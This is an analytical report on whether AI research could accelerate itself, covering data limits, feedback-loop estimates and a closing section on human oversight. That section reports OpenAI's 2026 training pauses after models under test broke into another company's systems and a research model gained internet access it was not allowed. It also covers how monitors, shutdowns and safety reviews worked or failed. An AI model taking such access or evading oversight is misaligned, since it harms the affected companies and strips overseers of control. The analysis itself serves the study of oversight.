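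Forethought is more concerned about data quality. Companies now improve their data by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and turning existing software into training tasks, all of which rely on skill that people already have. Forethought calls the highest quality that companies can easily reach this way the "human-quality ceiling". To go beyond it, AI would have to make better data than it had learned from, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor on the answer. This is possible because people and AI can often check a solution they couldn't have found, but it takes more work and compute than copying an expert.

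Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design most of them use, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist. A few AI-written papers won't be enough for models that need so many examples, so AI might match people at working with today's methods but fall behind them once it has to work with the new methods it invents. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". Companies could reduce the problem by generating large amounts of teaching material or by improving how AI learns, and it disappears once AI can learn from as few examples as people do.

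### Whether progress would still accelerate

Forethought argues that losing human data makes every step above human level harder by about the same factor, so if each step would have taken less time than the one before, it still will. In its example, steps of four months and one month become six months and one and a half months.

The table shows a test of this with a longer series. If data were plentiful, each step would take three-quarters as long as the one before. The handicap is the factor by which a data shortage lengthens a step.

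| Handicap | First four steps, in months | All steps together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 48 months |
| 1.5 at every step | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 72 months |
| 1.5 for two steps, then none | 18, 13.5, 6.8, 5.1 | 58.5 months |
| 1.5, growing by 10% a step | 18, 14.9, 12.3, 10.1 | 103 months |
| 1.5, growing by a third each step | 18, 18, 18, 18 | No limit |

A constant handicap lengthens the series by half, but progress still accelerates. The third row resembles a paradigm tax that companies eliminate early. A handicap that grows by a third at each step exactly cancels the acceleration, and one that grows faster makes progress slow down. Even growth of 10 per cent a step more than doubles the total time. Forethought says it would be surprised by a delay that large.

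The argument therefore requires the handicap to stay roughly constant. The stronger the acceleration was to begin with, the more the handicap can grow before cancelling it. In the law of motion, a constant handicap divides dA/dt by a fixed number. A handicap that grows in proportion to A^δ also raises β to β + δ, which lowers r. The median values of Davidson and Houlden leave almost no room for a data shortage that gets worse. With those values, each doubling of software takes about 97 per cent as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by only 3.5 per cent with each doubling would cancel the acceleration. Over ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in software, that handicap would rise from 1.5 to about 2.1.

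### What supports a constant handicap

Forethought expects a constant handicap because human data are equally absent from every step above the ceiling. That is true, but the length of a step depends on how much effort it takes to replace the data, and that effort could increase as the problems get harder.

The best support comes from fields where results are easy to check. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules determine who has won, so a game between superhuman players is as easy to check as one between beginners. Mathematics and coding partly share this advantage. AI can generate many problems, keep the ones whose answers it can verify, and train on those. According to Transformer, synthetic data already seem fairly effective at filling gaps in such fields.

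Training data for research taste cannot be checked automatically, because somebody has to run experiments to find out whether one research direction was better than another. Those experiments use the same chips that the AI researchers themselves run on. If data generation grew from 20 to 60 per cent of a fixed stock of compute, the share left for everything else would fall from 80 to 40 per cent, and the shortage of data would have become a shortage of compute.

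The Interconnects newsletter *State of play of AI progress* gives a more general reason for doubt, observing that each further task is getting more expensive to solve as companies scale up. This observation concerns AI that still learns largely from people, so past measurements of progress may already include some of the rising cost. But it gives no reason to expect the cost to stop rising once AI passes human level.

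Forethought also gives two reasons the handicap might be smaller. First, companies already work close to the human ceiling in many fields, and if progress there hasn't slowed, crossing the ceiling may not matter much. Second, data quality might get gradually harder to improve on the way to the ceiling and no harder after that. Past trends would then already include the slowdown, and progress above human level would accelerate more than forecasters expect. Forethought thinks a single jump in difficulty is more likely than this gradual increase.

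The paradigm tax is more likely to shrink than to grow if AI gets better at learning from few examples. One reader of Forethought's newsletter doubts that an intelligence explosion could begin before AI improves in this way, because research methods keep changing and a researcher needs to develop taste in new ones from limited experience. If that is right, the wait for this improvement comes before the explosion, when human researchers still do much of the work, so the later acceleration doesn't shorten it.

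AI companies could measure the handicap directly. They know how many expert hours and how much compute they used to make data for each generation of models, and could compare those amounts with the gain in ability. If equal gains required steadily more expert hours and compute, that would be evidence against Forethought's reply, especially if it happened in research skills that no automatic grader can score.

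### Learning the rest of the economy's work

An AI that was superhuman at AI research would still lack data on most other jobs. Forethought expects it to solve this by inventing a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. Sceptics usually object that skills don't transfer well between fields. Forethought replies that learning methods transfer even when the skills they produce don't. AlphaZero's method works for both chess and Go. The Transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning, which evolution shaped for hunting, also works for physics. AI companies could develop a method on coding and mathematics, test it on very different digital tasks such as computer games and accounting software, and then try it on some physical ones.

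These examples support only part of the claim. The Transformer did transfer to new fields, but it needed a large new dataset in each one, and the claim requires the ability to learn from little data to transfer. AlphaZero had perfect simulators and could play as many games as its training required. Human learning is the best example, although people have designed most jobs around what people can learn.

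Reed doubts that AI researchers confined to a data centre could tell whether their method was improving. He points out that project maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Simple tests may be even less reliable for tasks such as running a restaurant or winning an election. He also argues that some data don't exist until somebody acts. Customers reveal what they want by responding to a real product, and no simulation can supply those responses in advance. Such learning can be slow. Self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because safety limits how fast engineers can experiment on real roads.

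Forethought replies that people could collect the data quickly if they chose to. If a thousand people in each occupation recorded their work for four months, AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience in each one. It is less certain that companies would share what they know, since many now insist that AI suppliers never train on their data. An AI company could offer them more money than they would ever earn from the data, or give each an exclusive model.

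Forethought gives an example of how a deal to buy companies' data could fail. Three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9, but if only two sell, it earns $5 and the holdout takes $4. An equal split of $3 each would benefit everyone, but any one company could earn more by refusing to sell. Forethought still guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to do most work within a year of an intelligence explosion, because companies that refused would lose to rivals that sold.

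Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model the slower route that Reed describes, in which AI learns from the economy as it operates. Each task produces data whenever people or machines perform it, and the productivity of machines at that task is

f · D^η

where D is the accumulated data, f varies between tasks, and η (eta) lies between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, doubling the data raises productivity by 41 per cent. Data from one task can also help with similar ones. A core of closely related tasks may therefore automate quickly while the rest of the economy waits for useful data to reach it. Coding and AI research would be natural candidates for such a core.

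In this model, if the stock of machines is fixed and tasks can't too easily replace one another, AI eventually takes over nearly all tasks, but the last of them take a very long time. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, going from 10 to 5 per cent would take as long as it took to reach 10 per cent. Farboodi and colleagues find that the same feedback leads to explosive growth when the stock of machines can also grow.

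Their equations leave out the more efficient learning that Forethought expects. A method that got a thousand times as much out of each example would have the same effect as a thousand times the data, raising productivity about 32-fold if η is 0.5, but it would have no effect if D is zero. In a variant of the model, machines can't do a task until they have a minimum amount of data, which companies must pay people to produce. Better learning lowers that minimum, and Forethought's four months of recordings would probably exceed it for many office jobs. Recordings help much less with decisions whose results take years to appear, such as how to run a company for decades, because AI can't learn from an outcome before it happens.

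## Two 2026 calculations of whether progress can sustain itself

Forecasts of a software explosion usually start from the day AI can do all AI research, so they provide little information about how close companies are to a self-sustaining feedback loop. In 2026, two papers addressed this question using data on recent progress. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. In October, Tadepalli found acceleration in about half of his simulations.

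### How much each gain in ability has to add

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three elasticities. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research resembles r in earlier forecasts, except that research effort here includes compute as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff and experiment compute have also roughly tripled each year, so the return to research, which is the ratio of the two growth rates, is 1.

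They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so its elasticity with respect to algorithmic efficiency is 6.5.

Nobody has measured how strongly research effort responds to capability, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the response must be for progress to sustain itself. They get 1/(1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. Gaining one point on the index takes about 15 per cent better algorithms, which take about 15 per cent more research effort. If the more capable AI adds more research effort than that, progress speeds up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would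 have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to reach this threshold.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI benefited software engineers. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, and the product of the three elasticities is 0.56. To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to make engineers e^(16/6.5), or nearly twelve, times as productive.

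Even 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their uplift, and note that labour is only part of research effort. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour is given that weight, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point. The comparison also mixes models, because the staff were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

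But recent gains per point may have been much larger than the average over all 16 points. If the whole fourfold uplift came from the last nine points, each would have been worth about 15 per cent, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to keep rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### How firm the threshold is

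The threshold depends on two growth rates that outsiders know only roughly. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's hundredfold rise in coding inference within six months may mean research inputs are now growing much faster, but they keep the rate at threefold a year because inference was probably still a small part of spending. If inference kept growing at the hundredfold pace, however, it would need to be only 7 or 8 per cent of research spending to raise the growth of all inputs from threefold to sixfold a year.

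If inputs grew sixfold a year while algorithmic efficiency still tripled, the return to research would be ln 3/ln 6, or 0.61. Each point would then have to raise research productivity by about 25 per cent.

Algorithmic efficiency may be growing faster too. The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all kinds of improvement together. The table shows the threshold for each combination. Its percentages are changes in natural logarithms, so 16 gains of 15 per cent multiply to a nearly twelvefold increase.

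| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth of research inputs | Return to research | Gain needed per point | Uplift needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | Threefold | 1.0 | 15% | 12-fold |
| Threefold | Sixfold | 0.61 | 25% | 55-fold |
| Tenfold | Threefold | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2-fold |
| Tenfold | Sixfold | 1.3 | 12% | 6.8-fold |

With tenfold progress and threefold inputs, the fourfold uplift would already be enough to cross the threshold. The conclusion that AI has not crossed it therefore depends on which published estimates one combines. These estimates differ partly because they cover different years and different kinds of progress.

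Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using spending to estimate how much research effort rises as AI improves. An older study implies that one more point on the index is equivalent to 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. If inference accounts for a tenth of research spending, each point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. For each point to add 15 per cent, inference would have to account for at least half of the spending. This method probably understates the benefit of better AI because it treats a more capable model as extra copies of an old one.

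In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help AI find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. In a narrow acceleration, AI would improve faster and faster at optimising code, and perhaps at mathematics and other work that is easy to check. Its ability to do messier jobs might improve no faster than before, for example because it lacked the data to learn them.

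Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of algorithmic progress by 10 per cent but also makes further gains 10 per cent less useful for broad capabilities, the algorithms accelerate while broad progress stays at almost the same speed. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They add that it could become broad if AI, while pursuing better benchmark scores, discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

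Acceleration can also stop because AI helps with only part of the work. For example, training might have two stages that each use half the compute, only one of which AI can improve. Once AI makes that stage ten times as efficient, total compute has fallen by 45 per cent, and the other stage accounts for 91 per cent of what remains. Another one per cent improvement then saves 0.09 per cent of the total, compared with 0.5 per cent at the start, so this part of the loop is less than a fifth as strong as it was. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and least in designing new architectures.

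In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently derived a similar threshold. He divides how much a gain in AI's research ability adds to later research by how quickly further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, gains grow from one generation of models to the next. In his basic model, extra chips or staff speed up progress without changing the ratio. Fast progress is therefore not evidence that AI has crossed the threshold, and crossing it may be hard to notice.

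In Burtsev's equations, the growth rate of the gains also can't exceed ln(R)/τ, however much research a company does. Here R is the ratio and τ is the time an improvement takes to return as a better model. With a ratio of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, a gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise, progress can still be faster than exponential.

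Burtsev also shows that laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would do so alone. If two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.8 from their own research, and each adds 0.3 by learning from the other, their combined ratio is 1.1. A calculation from one company's figures could miss this effect. Cunningham and colleagues capture some of it because they measure algorithmic progress across the industry, which includes ideas that companies took from one another.

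### Improvements within AI's reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, propose that each generation of AI brings a one-time jump in progress, whereas in most forecasts better AI raises the pace of research and keeps it there. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people can reach all of them, but more slowly.

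If agents can reach a share q of the apples, the share left on the tree is

q·e^(−u−v) + (1−q)·e^(−u)

where u is the amount of searching people have done and v is the amount agents have done. Let q be 0.4. If only agents search, the share left never falls below 60 per cent, whatever the company spends on them. If people alone search until u is 1, 37 per cent is left. If agents have also cleared everything within their reach, 22 per cent is left.

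A company should therefore run agents until another dollar spent on people would buy as many improvements as one spent on agents, and then switch back to people. Running the agents again achieves little because they have already found the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty guess that agents in March 2026 could advance a well-studied program by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work, but that two agents could not do twice as much. Progress jumps again when a new model comes out that can find harder improvements. Frequent releases could make these jumps look like smooth growth.

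Some evidence supports this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. Around 20 of them helped, making training about 11 per cent faster, but he did not consider them groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT competition, the AI contributions that Cunningham and Shetty describe each cut training time by about 1 per cent by replacing slow code with faster equivalents. Muon, a new training method developed by people, cut it by 21 per cent.

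The July test in METR (2026), in which agents' results levelled off, also fits the model. Above a budget of between $0 and $3,000, depending on the AI model, money was better spent on people than on agents. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced real improvements. Newer agents improved their results further, but they still ran out of improvements they could find. METR tested agents working alone, so the results provide little evidence about how much the same models help people.

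Progress can sustain itself in the apple-picking model, because the improvements that agents find can make the next generation more capable and so extend its reach. Suppose agents extend their reach from 40 to 50 per cent of the tree, and the new apples raise the next generation's reach by 12 points, to 62 per cent. The following step is larger still if the apples in that stretch are just as dense, but progress slows if they become sparse above 62 per cent. The outcome depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain undiscovered just beyond the reach of current AI, which nobody knows.

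### Why cheaper AI and wider automation are both necessary

Tadepalli also distinguishes tasks AI can do from tasks only people can do, but he adds the cost of running AI. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency is the amount of research that a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks, so it rises when AI does a task better or with less compute.

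The table shows the results of his formula with σ = 0.61, his central value for how easily tasks replace one another. AI labour is the amount of human work AI could do with the available inference compute, relative to the company's staff. An entry of 1 would mean as much research as people do without AI.

| AI labour compared with human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
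|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

With half of the tasks automated, a hundredfold increase in AI labour barely helps, because people still have to do the other half. If a company has ten times as much AI labour as human labour, raising automation from 90 to 99 per cent of tasks adds nothing, because its total labour is still 11 times its human workforce, however many tasks the AI labour is spread over. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI becomes cheaper to run and takes over more tasks, both fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

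Human tasks limit research to m^(−1/(1−σ)) times its original amount, where m is the share of tasks only people can do. Halving m raises this limit almost sixfold at a σ of 0.61, but only doubles it at a σ of zero, which is Amdahl's law. If 5 per cent of tasks stayed human-only forever, the limit would be more than 2,000 times the original amount at a σ of 0.61, compared with 20 times under Amdahl's law. A small permanent role for people could therefore rule out endless acceleration and still allow a very large speed-up.

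Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise finds that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold research back.

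### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli calculates returns to research separately for efficiency and capability, and both have to be above 1 for progress to sustain itself. The return for efficiency is the usual r. The return for capability is the number of times the limit from human tasks doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
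| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Capability looks comfortably high, but little data supports this. No public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has rated 378 categories of its own research work, but publishes only totals. Tadepalli therefore starts from METR's time horizons, attributing 46 per cent of their growth to software and the rest to compute. He then assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer.

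To estimate how much automation longer time horizons bring, he needs to know how much work long tasks contain. From the tasks that METR timed people on, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. Only 15 of those tasks took longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. When he also includes tasks of one to four hours, the estimate falls to 30 per cent, which would lower the capability return to about 1.4. If σ were also zero, the return would be about 0.5, and capability would become the obstacle.

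Task length is also an imperfect guide to which tasks AI can do. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days, although AI can complete other tasks of that length. If AI still can't do some short tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, longer time horizons won't lead to their automation.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of progress in efficiency, ranging from 9 per cent to more than threefold a year. He gives half the weight to a study of the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, because it is closest to the input he needs for his model. That study alone would give a return of 1.36. The other three, which measure savings in training, would together give 0.78. His central estimate of 1.07 therefore averages evidence from both sides of the threshold.

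The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in his simulations. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 85 per cent of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

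Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The model also excludes compute for experiments and for training, so a shortage of either could prevent acceleration even in simulations where both returns are above 1. But it also leaves out an explosion driven by research taste that surpasses that of the best human researchers, because it counts better judgment only as greater efficiency on a task.

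### Whether the answers conflict

| Input | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Fixed | Fixed |
| Inference compute | Fixed | Fixed |
| Experiment compute | Fixed | Omitted |
| Training compute | Fixed | Omitted |
| Data | No term in the calculation | Omitted |
| Savings in running AI | Separate loop in an appendix, not in the calculation | Responsive |

The main results are compatible because they describe different times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the average strength of feedback over a period when people still did most of the research. Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if recent trends in automation and efficiency continued. His model also gives weak feedback early on. If AI supplies a fifth of all research labour, for example, a one per cent gain in its efficiency adds only 0.2 per cent to the total. With an efficiency return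 of 1.07, feedback is then about 0.21, far below the threshold of 1, though it could exceed that threshold once AI does nearly all the work.

Their numbers are less consistent. Tadepalli divides by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues use threefold for all inputs. With their rate, his efficiency return would be 0.84, and progress in his central case would no longer accelerate. Their threshold would fall from 15 to 12 per cent if they used his rate. Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the growth rate because his model has no experiments. But if past progress depended on more compute for experiments, he credits labour with gains that came partly from compute.

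They also disagree about whether AI must become cheaper to run for progress to sustain itself. Tadepalli thinks it must, while Cunningham and colleagues treat these savings as an additional loop that could push progress over the threshold but isn't essential. They differ partly because they define terms differently. A model that does the same task better counts as more capable for Cunningham and colleagues, but as more efficient for Tadepalli. The rest is a real disagreement about whether research can keep accelerating if AI can do more kinds of work but no more work in total.

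The apple-picking model points to another bottleneck, which is how much agents are able to find. It assumes AI labour is plentiful, so making agents cheaper hardly matters once they have found everything within their reach. METR's test supports this for current agents. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so even free agents would have cut the total cost of those runs by at most about 30 per cent. Tadepalli, by contrast, finds that efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of his simulations.

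Both calculations can be right if the bottleneck changes over time. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI's inference compute could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Even 2 million is roughly a thousand times the staff of a leading company. In Tadepalli's formula, a thousandfold workforce that can do only half the tasks multiplies research by 5.8, so the tasks left to humans are the main obstacle at first. At his central rates, the limit set by human tasks would rise above the limit set by the supply of AI labour after cumulative research input had doubled about three times. After that, cheaper AI would matter more. This sequence depends on the limited evidence about long tasks, and experiments could become the bottleneck at any stage.

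### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could make and share without revealing how their algorithms work.

| Unknown | Data they request |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Training compute of models since 2024, including training after the main run; efficiency measured at several scales |
| Growth of research effort | Yearly spending on people, experiments and inference, with an index of their prices; staff numbers by seniority and role |
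| Response of research effort to capability | Controlled trials of how much more productive a better model makes researchers; the share of technical advances that AI produces |
| What agents can do alone | Results on real training problems for people, agents and both together, at different levels of spending |
| Role of data | Spending on data |

How strongly research effort responds to capability is the hardest of these to measure, because a trial would have to isolate the benefit of a slightly better model. At the 15 per cent threshold, a model one point better would raise anyone's output only slightly. A company could instead compare models eight points apart, for which the threshold would correspond to a 3.4-fold difference in research productivity. A trial could detect that much more easily. It would have to cover whole projects, since faster coding alone would not necessarily make research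 faster.

Tadepalli would prioritize efficiency. The price study he relies on covers open models over about a year and a half, but each laboratory could measure how much less inference compute its own models need to reach a fixed level of performance.

Companies publish some figures voluntarily, but Chan and colleagues find the coverage incomplete and uneven. They propose that governments consider requiring companies to send standard reports to regulators and independent auditors, including how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. They argue that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use only internally or don't specify which measurements to report.

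## Human oversight: OpenAI's pauses of 2026

Oversight uses staff time and compute, as other research work does, but it can also stop the rest of the work. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused parts of its most advanced research for safety reasons. It now also holds safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before release.

The main forecasts have no equation for human oversight. They either omit it or assume that nobody stops to check the work. *AI 2027* includes a slowdown only as an alternative ending. Past trends already reflect the time companies spent on testing, so a forecaster who speeds up those trends assumes that testing speeds up too.

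### When review takes as long as before

Suppose a new generation of models takes six months of research and one month of review. AI then makes the research ten times faster, but review still takes a month. The cycle falls from 7 months to 1.6, making it 4.4 times as fast, and review grows from 14 to 63 per cent of the total. By Amdahl's law, even instantaneous research could not make the cycle more than seven times as fast.

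The table varies the review. Research is ten times faster in every row after the first.

| Review | Length of cycle | Speed-up | Review's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, before automation | 7 months | 1 | 14% |
| Still one month | 1.6 months | 4.4 | 63% |
| AI does half of it ten times faster | 1.15 months | 6.1 | 48% |
| Grows to two months | 2.6 months | 2.7 | 77% |
| Company cuts it to a week | 0.83 months | 8.4 | 28% |

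*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, and the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. Automation could widen or narrow this gap. It can widen the gap because AI produces more code, experiments and decisions for people to check, and the results may be harder to understand. People who no longer do the work themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. If each generation of AI is a bigger jump than the last, a mistaken approval matters more.

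AI leaves far more complete records than human researchers do, and a company can monitor it continuously, which few employees would accept. Automation also frees researchers' time for review, but Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may spend that time making AI more capable, which adds to the work that needs checking.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company wanted to strengthen its security and monitoring after models under test had broken into another company's systems. It also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached "Critical", the highest level on OpenAI's scale of cyberattack ability. Smaller training runs continued, but the largest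 planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Forlini reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

The second pause came after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company also stopped running these models with tools. ChatGPT and other products kept working.

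Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days, or 7 per cent of a year. This total overstates the lost time in that other research continued, but understates it in that the August figure excludes the run that stayed on hold and the September figure excludes discarded work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run. The delay to that model therefore includes the time spent on the discarded training. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total.

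A 25-day delay hardly matters to a forecast for 2032, but it would lengthen a four-month takeoff by about a fifth. In the worked example, a two-week pause adds 7 per cent to the original seven-month cycle and 29 per cent to the automated one. A company that kept pausing equally often in each generation would therefore lose a growing share of its time as cycles got shorter.

### Which parts of oversight can speed up

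OpenAI estimates that automated monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much inference compute as the work it monitors. A fixed stock of inference chips can therefore run about 17 per cent fewer AI researchers. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, progress is about 9 per cent slower. Because monitoring grows in proportion to the AI workforce, this slowdown stays constant, like the one Forethought expects from missing data, and does not change whether progress accelerates.

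Human attention does not grow in the same way. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Suppose one false alarm a day takes someone the full 30 minutes to clear. With a hundred times as many agents and the same rate of false alarms per agent, clearing them would take 50 hours of staff time a day. The company would have to hire more people, accept more pauses, make the alarms more accurate or let AI clear them.

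OpenAI has faced these trade-offs. Earlier in 2026, it withdrew staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new tests and a monitor that can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue. OpenAI restored limited access and has since been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

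Stopping a model is already fast and accounts for little of the delay. In September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt. Stopping output that quickly could prevent a lot of harm, but detection and shutdown took less than three hours of the 11-day interruption. OpenAI spent nearly all the rest finding the cause, fixing it and testing the fix.

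AI can also do some of the oversight work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. It used its strongest models to attack its own research environment before restarting training, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found new weaknesses. AI is well suited to finding weaknesses because somebody can check whether the attack works. It is harder to confirm that a model has no hidden tendency to misbehave. An AI reviewer may share the fault it is looking for, so people have to check the reviewer.

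Some tests also take a minimum amount of time. OpenAI concluded from its experience with the long-task model that tests should last as long as the tasks a model will do in practice. If a model will work unattended for two weeks, the test takes two weeks. Running a hundred such tests at once gives more evidence but takes just as long. The minimum falls if models work faster and rises if companies give them longer assignments.

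### Reviews between stages

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's development into three stages, which are research, staff use and release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. Staff then use the model outside isolation, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short.

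The review before staff use matters most for recursive self-improvement because it delays a new model's work on the company's own code and systems. OpenAI already lets researchers use models in isolation, so part of the feedback loop can run before that review. The review before release mainly delays revenue, which affects research later through the money available for chips.

One piece of this work took 25 days, going by published dates. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, after more tests. This makes the month in the worked example look reasonable, although the 25 days cover one kind of risk in one model, and other work on Astra continued at the same time.

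Review may also move further into training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

A company could avoid much of the wait by reviewing one generation while it develops the next. With two review teams, the company in the worked example could finish a model every 0.6 months. But the feedback loop would be no shorter, because each model would still come into use 1.6 months after work on it began, and researchers would be developing new models with the help of older ones. Burtsev's limit on the growth of gains depends on this delay. If his ratio is 1.2, gains take at least 6.1 months to double with a delay of 1.6 months, compared with 2.3 months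 if researchers can use each model at once.

### A limit or a choice

OpenAI decided on both pauses itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy it published in April 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that the policy lets the company change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI began rewriting the policy in August 2026.

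Automation makes it more tempting to shorten reviews. In the worked example, a company that cuts its review from a month to a week develops models 12 per cent faster before automation than a rival that keeps the full month. Once research is ten times faster, the same cut makes it almost twice as fast as the rival. A company willing to keep the full review before automation might therefore feel unable to do so afterwards.

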